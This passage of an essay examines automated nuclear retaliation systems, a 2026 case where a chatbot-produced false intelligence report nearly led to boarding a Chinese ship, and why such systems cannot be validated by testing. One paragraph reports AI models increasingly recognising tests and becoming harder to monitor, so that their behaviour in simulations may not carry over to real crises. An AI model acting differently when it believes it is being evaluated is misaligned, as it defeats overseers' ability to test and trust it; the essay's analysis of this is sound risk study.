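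There is a reasonable argument that using AI in nuclear warning and response would make war less likely. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a dispute between scholars who think better warning would give leaders more time to consider a response and others who fear that automated decisions would escalate a crisis before people could step in. Both effects are possible, but the first is more plausible when AI advises people and the second when it acts by itself.

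The old false alarms offer a rough check on Agahi's proposals. A program that monitored the health of the equipment would very probably have caught the faulty chip of 1980, and one that compared tracks with known missiles should have rejected the Moon. It is less certain that a program would have caught the satellite alarm of 1983, because the system was new and engineers might have had few examples of that lighting to train a program on.

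The 1979 test scenario would have been harder still for a machine to recognise as false. It was designed to look like a Soviet attack, so a program that compared it with the expected pattern of an attack could have found an excellent match. Knowing where the data came from would guard against that error. A program that searched for anything unusual might have made the 1995 alarm worse, because the Norwegian rocket was unlike those previously launched from the site.

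Agahi also warns against relying too much on AI, citing the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. But former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the error was human.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A clearer case dates from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published on CNN's website on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI.

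According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like ordinary, checked work.

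Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and the whole account depends on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

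People caught the error by going back to the source, as officers had done in 1979, and commentators can read this as a success for human control. But people had also asked the question, accepted the answer, passed it on and sent the aircraft, and their involvement did not help until somebody checked the evidence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the language model was under direct human supervision throughout.

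An automated retaliation system would not need reports about ships, but the leaders who decide whether to arm it would read intelligence. Under a rule like NORAD's old one, which counted intelligence as a confirmation, an AI-written report could supply the second confirmation needed to treat a false sensor reading as real. If the AI had drawn its conclusion from the same faulty sensor, the report and the reading would not be independent, and readers might have no way to tell this from a report in the standard format.

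## Whether such a system can be validated before use

Before arming an automated retaliation system, a government would want evidence that the system would ignore every mimic and still respond to a real attack. Engineers call the work of gathering such evidence *validation*. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists who worked on missile defence and aircraft developed an argument that nobody can validate a system that has to work the first time. Applied to automated retaliation, it has four premises:

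1. A government can tolerate false activations only if they are extremely rare.
2. Showing by observation that they are that rare would take far more failure-free years than anyone has.
3. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack that kills a government to see how the system responds.
4. Nobody knows of a substitute test that resembles such an attack closely enough.

The system might work perfectly, but its owners could not know that before they needed it.

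False activations and missed activations require different evidence. A false activation can happen whenever the system is armed, so the useful measure is a rate, such as one in 1,000 years. For missed activations, which can happen only during an attack, the useful measure is the share of attacks that the system would miss. Good results on one measure can hide bad results on the other. For example, a system with its launch cable unplugged would never activate falsely but would miss every attack.

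### What forty quiet years would show

Suppose that false activations happen at random, *r* times a year on average. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. At 95 percent confidence, *n* quiet years therefore exclude only rates higher than

*r* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Perimeter has been in service for about 40 years without a false activation. Even if it had been fully automatic and armed all that time, its record could not exclude a rate of one false activation every 13 years. But only time spent armed counts as evidence, and no public source shows that Soviet or Russian leaders have ever armed it. A system armed for ten days in each decade would have only 40 days of evidence after 40 years.

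| Armed time without a false activation | Highest rate the record cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 40 days | One in 13 days |
| 10 years | One in 3 years |
| 40 years | One in 13 years |
| 3,000 years | One in 1,000 years |
| 330,000 years | One in 110,000 years |

The bottom row gives the limit on false activations for a government that wants 99 percent of activations to be responses to real attacks, if attacks come once in 1,000 years. A government that also counts the benefit of deterrence might accept one false activation in 1,000 years, but it would still need 3,000 years without a false activation to demonstrate that rate.

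Arming the system only in crises makes the target easier to meet. If the system is armed one day in 365, a limit of one false activation in 110,000 calendar years becomes one in about 300 armed years, and 900 armed years without a false activation would be enough. Conditions in those years would have to resemble a crisis, though, because a peacetime record may not predict how the system would behave during a conventional war.

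Testing many copies of a retaliation system at once would reveal a lot about faults in individual computers but, if the copies shared the same sensors, very little about how the system responds to events that mimic an attack. Light bulb manufacturers shorten reliability tests by running thousands of bulbs at once, and engineers could likewise run 33,000 copies of the system for ten years. However, copies that shared sensors would all be exposed to the same storms, blackouts and false readings.

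Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig, who describes this target, gives no number for it. An asteroid a kilometre across, which could do worldwide damage, is commonly estimated to hit Earth about once in 500,000 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that unauthorised launches are no more frequent than that would take 1.5 million years without one.

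Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth without waiting for an impact, because they can count asteroids and craters. The Soviet designers could also reason about the risk of an unauthorised launch, because they decided how many people had to take part in a launch decision and could estimate how likely each safeguard was to fail. The risk of a false activation is harder to estimate because it depends on events outside the system, and no one has a complete list of those events.

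### Why engineers distrust untested software

David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, made the problem of testing famous in June 1985 when he resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He explained his resignation in eight short essays. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that programmers make software reliable by trial and error, and keep repairing it in the field even after extensive tests. He had heard of programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence program would get no such repairs, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, and its programmers would not know which sensors and computers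 would still be working.

Some of this applies poorly to automated retaliation. SDI would have needed the largest software project ever attempted, whereas a program that counts explosions and checks a timer could be short enough for one person to read. But that program would also lack realistic tests and would have to run on equipment damaged by an attack.

The statistical part of the argument came from aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

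Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of software improvement to data from six experimental programs. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The limit calculated here for automated retaliation, one failure in 110,000 years, is about one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give that rate as the usual limit on catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, although the aircraft limit officially excluded software faults. They do not think it is excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

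Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a quiet record should lead an engineer to expect. If the engineer has no other information, the chance of getting through another *t* years after *t*₀ quiet ones is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 40 years without a failure has an even chance of running another 40 without one, and a one in 41 chance of failing in the next year. Such a trial can easily miss rare faults. In some large programs that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A 40-year trial would have less than a 1 percent chance of exposing any particular one of these faults.

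Extremely reliable products do exist. For a long time, American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating large numbers of them, and a country has only one retaliation system.

### How much confidence engineers need at the start

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found that their basic message still held. The lowest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so they rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever demonstrate a probability below about one in 10,000. They would now put more emphasis on confidence, meaning how sure an engineer is that a claimed failure rate is true.

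Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) made the same distinction and pointed out that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about such a claim. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which developed from this work, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a retaliation system will never activate falsely, but have no idea what the rate would be if they were wrong. The system is then armed for 40 years without a false activation. The worst rate to assume is now about one false activation in 40 years. A system that misfired every year would almost certainly have done so already, and one with a much lower rate would pose less danger. If the engineers are wrong and that worst rate applies, the overall chance of a false activation in the next armed year, taking into account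 their initial confidence and the 40 years of operation, is about 1 in 1,000.

If the engineers were 99 percent sure at the start, the same 40 years would lower the chance to about 1 in 11,000. If they were 99.9 percent sure, it would be about 1 in 110,000. This method can therefore reach the limit in the table without 330,000 years of observation, but only if the engineers were almost certain beforehand.

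A good track record is one way to gain such certainty. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* successes in *n* attempts, if the engineers start with no other information. They would therefore need eight flawless earlier systems to be 90 percent sure of the next one and 998 to be 99.9 percent sure. They would also need to verify that the earlier systems were flawless, which is the same problem they face with the new one.

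### Component tests and exercises

Engineers could test each part separately and calculate how the whole system would behave. They could shine lamps at the flash detectors, feed recorded earthquakes into the seismic program and cut the power to each communication link. These tests would show how often each part gives a false reading under the conditions tried, and whether it responds to the signal it is supposed to detect.

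The calculation is the weak step, because common causes can matter more than all the separate faults that the tests measured. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of them would occur together about once in 3 billion hours. If two versions instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

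Butler and Finelli cite a smaller-scale experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance.

Exercises test the connections between the parts. The Soviet rehearsal of November 1984 is evidence against one cause of missed activation, and more exercises would give better evidence. After 60 successes in a row, the rule of three would put the chance of failure in the rehearsed chain below about 5 percent. But every rehearsal uses intact equipment, so the figure would not apply to a chain that had just been attacked with nuclear weapons. Exercises provide almost no evidence about false activation, because each lasts only hours.

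### Simulated attacks

SDI's supporters answered Parnas mainly by pointing to simulation. The New York Times (1985) reported that Commander Offutt, an SDI official responsible for battle management, was convinced that computer simulations could provide realistic tests. A Heritage Foundation paper argued that a computer would have to treat every simulated attack as real, since it could not tell the difference. But the programme's own study, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative. Final report*, found that the available technology would probably fall short of the programme's needs.

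Computers are now fast enough for simulation to overcome the shortage of testing time. Butler and Finelli had already made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a retaliation system might receive one suspicious combination of readings a month. If engineers could simulate each combination in a tenth of a second, the test that takes a million years for a flight computer would take 16 days. A computer that simulated one day of sensor readings in a millisecond would get through 330,000 years in about a day and a half.

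The result would then describe the simulated world. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that when testing becomes easy, the main doubts concern the equipment that generates the tests and the *oracle*, the program or person that decides whether each response was correct. To measure false activation, the simulator must include every important kind of event that can look like an attack, in roughly the right proportion. A simulator built in early 1960 would probably have left out radar echoes from the Moon.

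Even a small doubt of this kind limits what simulation can show. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that they have left out an event that would trigger the system once a century. That possibility adds one in 10,000 to the expected number of false activations a year, which is 11 times the limit of one in 110,000. Simulating another million years with the same simulator would not reduce it.

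Simulation is weaker still on missed activation, because the simulated attacks would contain only the designers' guesses about a real one.

The Heritage Foundation's point about computers holds for a fixed program that counts explosions, but is no longer a safe assumption about AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models have also become better at recognising tests. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the AI company Anthropic's figure that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three of its other models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour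 changed.

If a retaliation system used such a model to assess evidence, the model's caution in simulated crises might not carry over to a real one. The model might also mistake a real attack for another exercise.

### Running the system disconnected

Instead of using a simulator, engineers could connect the system to its real sensors, leave the launch line disconnected, and log every time it would have acted. This is probably the best available test for false activation, because it exposes the system to real events that resemble an attack, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

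The Bomb Alarm System was in effect a trial of this kind. It had run for a little over three years when the 1965 blackout exposed the circuit errors that caused its two false red alarms. A disconnected retaliation system could reveal similar errors just as harmlessly.

It could also run every day of the year, so it would collect evidence much faster than a system that a government armed only in crises. Near misses would be especially useful. If the trigger condition had four parts and three of them were met at the same time twice in ten years, the engineers would know that the system was less safe than its record of no false activations suggested.

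The rule of three still applies, so a ten-year trial without a false verdict could not exclude a rate of one false verdict every three years. Repairs make this worse because they can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repaired system except another long run without failure. If engineers updated the software every five years, the current version would never have a record of more than five years without a false verdict.

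The trial would provide little evidence about missed activation because it would contain no attack. It could still show how often sensors were out of service and whether the system detected these outages.

### Safety cases and aviation rules

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers could combine the component tests, simulations and disconnected trial in one, and state how far each claim depends on the others. Reviewers would then see which assumption matters most for false activation, such as the independence of two sensors, and how much the claims about missed activation depend on guesses about what an attack would destroy. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining different kinds of evidence would justify only slightly stronger claims.

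Other industries have had to decide what to do when the evidence is insufficient. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on some common methods of predicting software reliability because their results did not justify confidence. Aviation authorities instead require careful development and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini criticized the authorities for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

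Airliners certified in this way have a very good safety record, and a defender of automated retaliation could fairly cite it against anyone who would forbid every system that lacks statistical proof. But the aviation industry learned how safe its software was from millions of flights, and it investigated crashes and corrected their causes. A government could hardly rely on false activations to improve a retaliation system in the same way.

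In draft guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators told reactor designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism. In a retaliation system, the equivalent would be something outside the software that could stop a launch, such as a crew. That would lower the risk of false activation but raise the risk of missed activation, and the system would no longer be fully automated.

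### What a formal proof covers

A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. By 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. Developments since then have supported McCarthy. By 2026 AI had greatly reduced the work needed to produce computer-checked proofs, and a short trigger program should be one of the easier cases.

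For a rule that requires several explosions plus silence, a proof could show that the program never issues an order unless a person has armed it, it has counted enough reported explosions, and no valid message has arrived within the waiting time. The proof could also exclude errors like the one that shut down the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computers. This would rule out programming mistakes as a cause of false activation, unless the proof or the tools that checked it contained errors. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

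A proof could also show that the program always issues the order when the conditions hold, as long as the computer is working, but it might not be working during an attack. Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he thought the assumptions in that proof were extremely unrealistic.

The larger problem is that a program can meet its specification and still respond wrongly to real events. The program detects explosions only through sensor messages, so even one proved to meet its specification would have counted the two false red alarms of 1965 as explosions. It would also launch at the wrong country after an attack by a third state.

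Parnas himself objected that a specification "might be wrong or incomplete". Making proofs easier to produce would not solve this problem. An AI system could help engineers look for omissions, but no computer can check mathematically that a specification lists every event that could be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

### Why warhead locks are easier to validate

The designers of warhead locks had a similar problem, but they could choose the signal that would open the lock. They could not test how a weapon's electronics would respond to every possible crash or fire. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) calls that response "unknown and unknowable". Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, therefore designed a lock that accidents would be very unlikely to open.

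The lock, called a stronglink, opens only when it receives a *unique signal*, a fixed sequence of two kinds of event that Mueller and colleagues label A and B. The lock compares each event with a pattern that engineers typically cut into steel teeth. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one step. A single wrong event locks it in a safe position, so the lock allows only one attempt. If the sequence had 24 events, a random source would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing it in that attempt.

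Signals produced in an accident may follow a pattern, as when a damaged circuit repeats the same pulse, so engineers choose sequences that such a circuit is especially unlikely to produce. They then have to predict only how the lock and the device that supplies the signal will behave in an accident. The wiring between them can behave in almost any way, provided that nothing in it stores the sequence.

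Designers of a retaliation system could use the same method for the arming command, so that a lightning strike or short circuit would be very unlikely to switch the system on, but not for the trigger condition, because they cannot choose the signals a nuclear explosion gives off. The warhead locks would not help either, because a false activation produces a valid order, which would open them.

A warhead that has been in a fire should become useless, but a retaliation system has to keep working after an attack has damaged it. Its designers therefore cannot make it shut down at the first wrong signal without causing missed activations.

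### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct *fail-safe reviews*, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems largely behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may have invalidated both assumptions. For an automated retaliation system, the assumption about testing would be doubtful even without AI.

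Reviewers could look for specific weaknesses, although they could not supply the missing 330,000 years. They could trace the backup lines to see whether any pass through the same relay station, and read the logs of a disconnected trial for near misses. They could also ask whether staff had dropped any checks since engineers measured the error rates. Correcting such faults would make false activation less likely, but nobody could say by how much.

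Secrecy would limit what a review could achieve. The reviewers would need access to the trigger condition and the sensor records, which governments guard closely. People in the targeted country, who are most at risk from a false activation, would have to take the findings on trust.

The reviewers would also need a standard for accepting the system. If a government required no more than one false activation in 110,000 years, no trial could show that the system met that limit. The government could accept a weaker limit, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is a political choice about acceptable risk, and that officials should not disguise it by claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.
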